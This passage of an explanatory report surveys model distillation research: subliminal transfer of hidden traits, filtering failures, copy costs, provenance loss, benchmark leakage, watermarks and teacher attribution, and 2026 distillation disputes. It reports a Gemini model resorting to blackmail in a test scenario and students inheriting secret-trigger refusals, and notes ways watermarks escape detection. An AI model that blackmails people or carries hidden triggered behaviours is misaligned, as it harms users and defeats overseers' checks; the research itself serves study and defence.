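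Someone copying one of the strongest models may have no better model to check the samples with. Hao and colleagues raise this problem for self-training in general and propose improving the samples as the model generates them. They use a small labelled set, under 5% of the training data in each domain, to find the directions in the model's internal activations that matter most for correct answers. They restrict some of the activations to those directions during generation and train on the output without checking it. They report gains of up to 13% over other self-training methods.

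### Traits that leave no visible sign

A filter can only remove what it detects. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a student model can pick up a teacher's preference from data that never mention it, an effect they call subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

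1. Tell a model in its system prompt that it loves, say, owls. This is the teacher.
2. Have it continue 30,000 lists of random numbers.
3. Remove every answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, without the system prompt, on these lists.
5. Ask this student for its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a control student trained on numbers from a model with no such prompt.

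In many cases, the students named the teacher's favourite more often than the control did, and the effect was larger for politicians than for animals. Qwen2.5 7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher, while the control named him in 0.06%. A simple classifier could hardly tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control's, scoring 0.53 where guessing would score 0.50.

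But the effect varied by model and by animal. It was weaker in Google's Gemma 3 4B than in Qwen, and barely present in Mistral's Ministral 8B. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals. Training on numbers from teachers with a favorite animal also disrupted Qwen's answers in general, and only about half still named a single animal as requested.

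Cloud and colleagues' explanation applies when teacher and student start from the same weights, and a simplified version of it is short. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change $v$. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $Jv$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^\top J v$. The inner product of this change with the teacher's is

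$$v^\top(\eta J^\top J v) = \eta\,\|Jv\|^2 \ge 0$$

so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the two models had different starting weights, each would have its own $J$ and the guarantee would disappear. A student that copies a model from its own base meets this condition exactly.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much shared origins matter, using small base models with known starting weights and pre-training data. They counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student, and measured how much the probability of naming the animal rose in those cases.

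| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer can therefore occur without a shared base model, but it is far stronger with one. Part of the signal is in the overall frequencies of the numbers. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40–92% of the effect remained in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. A filter that inspects one example at a time can't detect a difference in frequencies across the whole dataset.

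Whether subliminal learning would occur in a full copying run is less clear. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The effect was strongest with an intermediate number of added weights and vanished when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a Qwen student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 13% when the test had no system prompt, close to the original rate of 9%. Tang and colleagues did observe the effect after training all the weights, but only in a 160-million-parameter model. The dependence on context offers less protection than it seems to, because a copied assistant normally uses the same chat template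 in training and in use, and Nief and colleagues found that the learned preference was tied to the template's tokens when the system prompt was empty.

In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) banned tokens that carried the signal while the teacher was writing, and the trait often reappeared elsewhere. A snail-loving teacher that could no longer write digits wrote "snail" instead of numbers. When they banned that word, it wrote "snai", and when they banned words starting with "sna", it wrote "snill" and "snoo". Even so, the widest ban they tested on a student reduced transfer to a quarter, although the character frequencies of two different teachers remained 81% as far apart as before. A filter applied after generation should be safer in this respect, because the teacher can't move the signal elsewhere in text it has already written, but the filter still lets through whatever it fails to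 recognise.

### Removing examples without removing the behaviour

Two 2026 posts on the AI Alignment Forum describe failures to filter unwanted behaviours out of ordinary SFT data. In the first, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the Olmo 3 7B base model with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, 1% of its SFT data. They chose seven behaviours that became more common, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored every example for its likely contribution to each behaviour, removed the top-scoring 10% or 25%, and retrained on the rest.

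Removing the examples that scored highest for a behaviour generally worked no better than removing examples at random, except for refusing harmful requests. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% that scored highest for this behaviour didn't make the model use such phrases less. The scoring methods were not obviously at fault. In a test dataset with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless ones, a language model acting as judge identified 97% of the risky examples. Removing the examples it flagged cut the rate of harmful answers from 18.7% to zero.

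Rosser and Lee suspect that the base model had already learned these behaviours as parts of an assistant character, because its mid-training data included similar conversations. Any training that makes the model act as an assistant would then bring them out together. Training on coding problems alone supports this explanation, since it produced most of the behaviours, though not refusal. When they started from a version of the base model without mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better.

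Filtering reduced only one behaviour, refusal. Filters like Magpie's tend to remove it, even though someone copying a model might want to keep it.

The results come from a rough imitation of real post-training. Rosser and Lee's model gave a usable assistant answer only 49% of the time, against 98% for the released Olmo 3, which makes small changes in behaviour hard to measure. A reader who tried a quick replication questioned the result on bold type. Rosser and Lee had removed the bold markers from the training data without reducing the model's use of bold. In the reader's version, removing them from the right examples did reduce it, and the base model already used bold in 69% of its answers instead of 29%. The reader warned that the replication might contain errors, and its results don't apply to the other behaviours.

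In the second post, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind replaced answers as well as removing them. The team studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash after SFT: it sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario, and expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong. The team fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash's base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data, varying which models wrote the answers. The blackmail and the doubts about the date persisted with answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro but largely disappeared with Olmo's original answers, which other models had written. Distress depended more on the prompts than on which model answered them.

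The team then changed only the prompts most relevant to each trait. For the doubts about the date, these were the 7% of prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they were the 5% where either answer involved role-play.

| Relevant prompts | All other prompts | Does the trait appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Yes |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | No |
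| Removed | Gemini's answers | Yes |

Removing the relevant prompts had almost no effect, but having another model answer them eliminated the trait. The team thinks that when no example shows the student what to do in a situation, its behaviour there follows from the rest of the data, which still reflect Gemini's habits. Another model's answer gives it something specific to learn instead. The team considers subliminal learning an unlikely cause because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights. However, Tang and colleagues found some transfer between unrelated models, which weakens this argument. The blackmail comparison is also imperfect, since Olmo may avoid blackmail only because it rarely notices the opportunity.

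If these preliminary findings hold more widely, someone who copies a model and merely discards its worst samples will probably copy its unwanted behaviors too. Removing them would require another model to answer the relevant prompts, which would make the result less of a copy.

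## Costs, licences and tracing: evidence from practice

Keeping data secret protects a developer only if the data are expensive to replace. Published figures from the copying experiments give a rough price for a copy, and it is low. It is much harder to find out afterwards whose text went into the copy.

### What a copy costs

Xu and colleagues put the cost of sampling 1,000 instructions with answers at $0.12 for Llama 3 8B Instruct and $1.10 for the 70B model. They used 206 Nvidia A100 chip-hours to produce 3 million examples from the smaller model and 614 to produce 1 million from the larger one, which implies a price of just under $1.80 per chip-hour in 2024. At the same cost per example, the roughly 930,000 examples in the OLMo 2 experiment would cost $112 with the 8B model or $1,023 with the 70B model.

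Tülu 3 is the best guide to the cost of the training run because its SFT mixture is almost the same as OLMo 2's. Lambert and colleagues trained their final 8B model on 32 Nvidia H100 chips for six hours, or 192 GPU-hours. The table uses an assumed rental price of $2 to $4 per H100-hour.

| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling 930,000 examples (8B or 70B source) | $112 | $1,023 |
| One SFT run, 192 GPU-hours | $384 | $768 |
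| Total | $496 | $1,791 |

The total cost depends little on the assumed GPU price. At $10 per GPU-hour, the training run would cost $1,920, and the whole copy would still cost less than $3,000.

This sum excludes several expenses. The filter model would have to process about 850 million tokens, so every $1 charged per million tokens adds $850, and rewriting the text would add at least as much again. Filtering also raises the cost of sampling because it discards examples. Xu and colleagues kept 300,000 of the 3 million examples from the 8B model, and at that rate 930,000 usable examples would cost about $1,120 to sample instead of $112. The sum also leaves out evaluation, preference tuning, reinforcement learning and failed attempts. Lambert and colleagues trained their 8B model with five random seeds, which alone would take 960 GPU-hours.

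The largest omission by far is the cost of training the base model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. OLMo 2 7B was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, which gives $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ operations. An H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 118,000 hours, which would cost $240,000 to $470,000 at the same rental prices. The copier pays none of this because the Allen Institute gives the base model away.

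Anyone who can sample from the bare template already has the finished model and could use it directly. The extracted data are still useful because people can train a different base model on them or mix them with other data, and a competitor can learn from them roughly what the developer trained on.

Human-written data costs far more than sampled data. Xu and colleagues call human collection time-consuming and labour-intensive but give no price. If a writer earned $20 an hour and took 15 minutes per example, 930,000 examples would cost $4.65 million, thousands of times the cost of sampling. Someone copying OLMo 2 saves less than this, because people did not write most of the original answers either. The Tülu mixture has 9,500 examples from No Robots, a dataset by paid expert writers, and 7,132 from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. At the same $5 each, those 16,632 examples would cost about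 $83,000.

The work of deciding which data to include is harder to price. Lambert and colleagues built a separate mixture for each skill, combined them, then added and removed datasets over several rounds of training. Someone copying the model benefits from those decisions only to the extent that the model's samples reflect the mixture, and they may not for rare types of instruction. Such gaps are cheap to fill, though. The SmolLM2 team needed 550,000 raw samples from a 72B model to get 36,000 usable constraint examples, and those samples would cost about $600 at Xu and colleagues' price for a 70B model.

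### One example's route from GPT-4o to a copy

Developers pay for data, and someone also has to check who wrote each part and on what terms. One of the 29,980 constraint examples in the Tülu 3 data illustrates what happens to that information in a copy.

| Step | Who contributes | What a record can still show |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | A team member writes a sample demand, such as a fixed number of paragraphs | Author and purpose |
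| Generation | GPT-4o (August 2024 version) writes a new instruction and its answer | Model, date and OpenAI's terms |
| Publication | Lambert and colleagues filter the examples and publish the dataset | Dataset name and licence |
| Training | OLMo 2's weights change slightly | The list of datasets, but no link from the weights to any example |
| Extraction | OLMo 2 writes something similar | "Sampled from OLMo 2" |
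| Filtering | Gemini 2.5 keeps the text or alters it | "Sampled from OLMo 2, processed by Gemini 2.5" |

Information about who wrote an example is lost mainly at the training step. The loss function receives only tokens, so a label identifying GPT-4o as the author of an answer has no effect on the weights. When OLMo 2 later writes a similar example, nothing shows whether it derives from GPT-4o's text or a volunteer's.

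Before training, Lambert and colleagues removed examples that contained certain keywords, such as "OpenAI", and answers with information about models or their developers. This helps stop a model from naming the wrong company as its maker, but it also removes the plainest signs of where an answer came from.

More than one model can contribute to a single training example. For the 34,999 Python exercises, GPT-4o wrote the questions and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the programs. If OLMo 2 reproduces one of these exercises and Gemini tidies it up, the student model trains on text shaped by models from four organisations, but its owner knows only about OLMo 2 and Gemini.

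The licence gets lost in the same way. According to Barbero and colleagues, the Allen Institute releases OLMo 2 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. That licence covers what the institute allows a copier to do, but it can't grant rights that belong to other people whose text the model repeats.

For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues accepted only datasets with clear and correct licences. Many public datasets are compilations of others, so the team traced the parts by hand and removed those with problems. They replaced ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, with WildChat because the ShareGPT users had never agreed to the conversations being released or used for training. They also removed the part of the UltraFeedback dataset that came from ShareGPT, and decided against using HelpSteer2 because its prompts came from ShareGPT too.

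Nobody can filter extracted text by the source of the original training data. A model trained on ShareGPT would write ShareGPT-like conversations without labelling them, so anyone who wanted to exclude them would have no list to work from. People who use Magpie's Llama 3 examples, for instance, can find out which model wrote them, but not whose conversations that model learned from.

### Is distillation indirect training on the original data?

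Barbero and colleagues argue that if a model repeats its training data, a competitor who trains on its outputs is also training, at least in part, on the original data. The obvious objection is that similar outputs don't give the competitor the data itself. Someone with 930,000 samples can't tell which are near-copies and which are inventions, and can't recover the examples the model never reproduced.

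Both sides have a point, because the claim is about influence and the objection is about text. Influence runs along a chain, from the original data $D$ to the source model $M$, the samples $G$ and the student $S$. If this chain is the only connection, information theory sets a limit:

$$I(D;S) \le I(D;G) \le I(D;M)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. The student can't hold more information about the original data than the samples do. This limit is looser in the OLMo 2 experiment because information about the original data could also reach the student in other ways. The student's base model had already seen much of the same material in mid-training, and Gemini may have seen the public datasets too.

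"Indirect training" is a fair description as long as it isn't taken to mean that the copier has the dataset. The distinction affects what a developer can complain about, because a competitor can gain most of a dataset's commercial benefit without possessing it. A person whose conversation was in the dataset may care only about whether a model reproduces their words.

Influence doesn't even require similar text, as experiments with benchmark questions show.

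### Benchmark scores that pass through a teacher

If a source model has trained on a benchmark's questions, its inflated score may carry over to a copy whose own data contain no benchmark questions.

Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, gave an extreme demonstration. They trained a teacher on the test questions of GPQA, the graduate-level science benchmark, then trained a student on medical exam questions with the loss

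$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}$$

The first part of the training objective rewards correct answers to the medical questions, and the second rewards matching the teacher's numerical scores for each option. A two-layer version of BERT rose from its normal 25.8% on GPQA, about the same as guessing, to 73.9%. Llama 3.2 3B, a far more capable model, reached only 39.4%. The tiny BERT almost certainly doesn't know more science than Llama, so nearly all of its gain must come from leaked answers. *Training on the Test Model* (2024) found a similar effect in models that rank search results, where students of contaminated teachers could match or beat normally trained ones without seeing the test data.

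Those students saw the teacher's probabilities, which carry much more information than text, but extracted data contain only text. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, therefore also tested text. They trained teachers on benchmark questions, had them write either answers to 3,000 unrelated questions or 3,000 lists of numbers, and trained students on that output. For one student, Qwen3-0.6B, they repeated the experiment with an ordinary teacher as a control.

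| Benchmark and training text | Before | After, ordinary teacher | After, benchmark-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, unrelated answers | 26.3 | 26.3 | 31.3 |
| GPQA, numbers | 26.3 | 28.3 | 29.8 |
| ARC-Challenge, unrelated answers | 50.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, numbers | 50.0 | 47.4 | 56.3 |

The GPQA result is weak evidence because the test has 198 questions and most settings had a single training run. Five points is about ten questions, and the difference between the two teachers' number lists is three questions. Across all four students, training on the unrelated answers raised GPQA scores by an average of 4.8 points, or 9% to 19% of the gap between each student and its teacher.

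The results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, are more convincing because it has 1,172 test questions and the scores of the two teachers' students differ by eight or nine points. However, this teacher was trained only on the training questions, so its students learned something useful for the task rather than leaked answers. The effect was also confined to the Qwen models. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that Google's Gemma students had little room to improve. That fits the larger one, which already scored above its teacher, but the smaller one started almost 11 points below the teacher and gained only 0.3 points from the same kind of text.

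Copying a model from its text seems to miss rare behaviours that never appear in the samples. The same researchers trained teacher models to refuse any request that contained a secret trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text refused 1.7% of triggered requests, compared with 2.2% for the base models. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities refused up to 85.5%.

In copying experiments, a student and its source can have equal scores partly because both benefit from the same leaked questions. Lambert and colleagues gave the Tülu 3 data some protection against this, for example by removing 11.3% of one maths dataset because it overlapped with the MATH benchmark. But they treated a dataset as contaminated only if it overlapped with more than 2% of a benchmark's questions. Checking the extracted text for benchmark questions again would be sensible, although it would miss anything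 passed on through unrelated text.

### Watermarks

If the text carries no label, a developer can try to put one in. A common kind of watermark uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list at every step, then makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count. If a share $\gamma$ of tokens would be green by chance, a text with $g$ green tokens out of $T$ gets the score

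$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

and a high score is unlikely without the watermark.

A student trained on watermarked text learns a faint preference for the teacher's green tokens. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes this as a diluted version of the teacher's watermark. A tester can compensate for the dilution by collecting as much of the student's text as needed. Suppose a quarter of tokens would be green by chance and 26% of the student's tokens are green. In 400 tokens that is an excess of four, which is too small to detect. In 100,000 tokens it is an excess of 1,000, or about seven standard deviations.

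*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) reported detectable traces of the watermark in a Llama model fine-tuned on watermarked instructions and answers, with p-values below $10^{-31}$ for three teachers. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) applied the same idea to benchmarks. A publisher who watermarks the questions can later test whether a model was trained on them.

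Most watermarks of this kind are added during sampling, so they are useless against template sampling, where the person running the open-weight model also runs the sampling software and can leave the watermark out. The watermark has to be in the weights. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a watermark built into the weights of models made of many specialised parts called experts. The researchers had two watermarked models continue 40,000 passages of web text, then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on the results. The detector flagged 79.2% and 81.1% of the texts from the resulting student models, compared with 1.4% and 1.3% of the texts from students trained on unmarked models' output. At those rates, a hundred texts from a suspect model would leave little doubt about whether it was trained on watermarked output.

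The tests did not include attempts to remove the watermark, such as having a second model rewrite the samples. Fine-tuning the student further on other data may also weaken the trace.

### Identifying the teacher without a watermark

Two methods from 2026 look for traces that nobody planted. They differ mainly in what the tester needs to have.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a suspect model $S$ with an earlier version of itself, $R$. They collect answers from several candidate teachers and calculate, for each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$,

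$$f = \ell_R(x,y) - \ell_S(x,y)$$

where $\ell$ is the model's average loss per token. A high value means the suspect finds the answer more predictable than its earlier version did. The candidate with the highest average is the likely teacher. The earlier version is essential. When Rawat and colleagues used only the suspect's own likelihoods, the method never picked the right teacher for two of the three they tested, because some models' answers are easy to predict for everyone.

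Researchers trained 24 small student models on maths answers from three teacher models and kept the 19 that improved. Their tracing method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. In one student, as few as 32 training examples left a trace.

That test assumes the teacher is among the candidates. A real investigator must also decide whether any candidate was the teacher, and on this task the method detected 13 of 19 students. It detected all 12 students of the two teachers that write out long reasoning, but only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3 70B.

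SCOUT, the method Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) present in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, requires only text. It replaces each word with a part-of-speech tag and counts sequences of three to five tags.

1. Average each candidate's counts over many prompts to make a profile of its grammar.
2. Drop the patterns that all candidates use about equally.
3. Measure the distance $\delta_i$ between the suspect's answer to prompt $i$ and each candidate's profile.
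4. Correct for the fact that some profiles are close to everything. If $\mu_i$ is the average distance from the other candidates to this profile and $\sigma$ is the spread of those distances, the score is

$$Z = \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\delta_i - \mu_i\right)$$

5. Name the candidate with the lowest score, but only if it beats the runner-up by a set margin.

The table shows how both methods performed on students with known teachers. To measure false alarms, the researchers removed the real teacher from the list and counted how often the method named a different teacher.

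| Method and test | Teachers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rawat and colleagues, maths | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| The same, with a teacher not used to set the threshold | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| SCOUT, maths | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| SCOUT, conversation | 15 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

Zero false alarms in 19 trials is only limited reassurance, because a method with a true false-alarm rate of 15% would produce that result about one time in 20. The results also depend on who runs the test. When Jang and colleagues tried Rawat and colleagues' method on a matching set of maths student models, it detected 11 of 19 and raised three false alarms, which rose to ten when the teacher was unfamiliar.

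SCOUT's most impressive result is on models that other groups had trained further. Twelve public models were built from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and most of the 12 then went through reinforcement learning. SCOUT traced all 12 to DeepSeek-R1, on both maths and ordinary conversation. The other method matched SCOUT on maths if it had the model from before the distillation, but on conversation it traced none with one set of prompts and four with the other.

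Both methods have weaknesses that would matter in a dispute. The accuracy of Rawat and colleagues' method fell to zero when they had only DeepSeek-R1's final answers and not its reasoning, which makers of closed reasoning models often hide. SCOUT's accuracy drops sharply when the list includes close relatives of the teacher. Further fine-tuning can also hide an earlier teacher completely, so Jang and colleagues warn that failing to detect a teacher doesn't prove that nobody used it.

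Either method would have difficulty tracing an extracted copy of OLMo 2, because GPT-4o wrote many of the answers OLMo 2 learned from and the copy's grammar might resemble both. A student trained legitimately on the public Tülu 3 data would probably look much the same as one trained on extracted text. Jang and colleagues found something similar in Dream-7B, which moved measurably closer to both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the sources of its instruction data. Such tests can narrow down whose style a model has, but they can't show how the model acquired it.

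### The accusations of 2026

Company terms are stricter than most dataset licences. According to Jang and colleagues, Anthropic's commercial terms, in force since June 2025, and OpenAI's current terms forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs. In 2026 both companies accused Chinese competitors of doing so.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). That is about 17 times the number of examples in the OLMo 2 experiment, though not every exchange necessarily became a training example. Anthropic described distillation itself as widely used and legitimate. Reporting for Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation in a long debate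 over the line between fraud and standard practice.

In a June letter that Reuters saw, Anthropic blamed operators linked to Alibaba for the largest distillation campaign it knew of. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported the accusation (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

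After several US agencies issued a joint advisory in September, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026) also reported the dismissal, which came shortly before planned talks between the two countries. In July, the Chinese government had itself accused US companies of training on Chinese data, according to *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026), an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle.

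*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes several independent researchers who saw no evidence that Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and some who pointed to its technical innovations. Practice varied among Chinese companies. ByteDance's founder reportedly banned the distillation of rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

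The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Distillation is common practice, but that doesn't rebut a charge of using fake accounts. Account records, even if accurate, show that someone collected outputs, not that a particular model was trained on them. Outsiders can't inspect the records. They can run tests like SCOUT on the released models, but those tests have the error rates above and give weaker results when many candidates have learned from one another. Rawat and colleagues tried their method on DeepSeek-R1 and found OpenAI's o1 among the closest matches. They call such results preliminary and insufficient for definite conclusions. One of the six authors works at OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer.

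None of these accusations concerns template sampling, because that method applies to open-weight models. Providers of closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT control the template, so their customers have to supply their own prompts and collect the answers. Barbero and colleagues note that a customer might be able to imitate the special tokens in ordinary text, and say later work will have to establish how serious that threat is.

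### What a disclosure rule can show

Disclosure is an alternative to detection. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's 2025 template for that summary has a section where providers are to name the general-purpose models that generated their synthetic data.

This would settle some disputes if providers answered truthfully, but it covers only the models used directly. The owner of an extracted OLMo 2 copy could truthfully name OLMo 2, and perhaps Gemini 2.5 for the filtering, without mentioning GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A reader could still find those two because the Allen Institute published its data and Lambert and colleagues described which models wrote which parts. For a copy made from Llama 3, a reader could trace the sources no further back than Meta.
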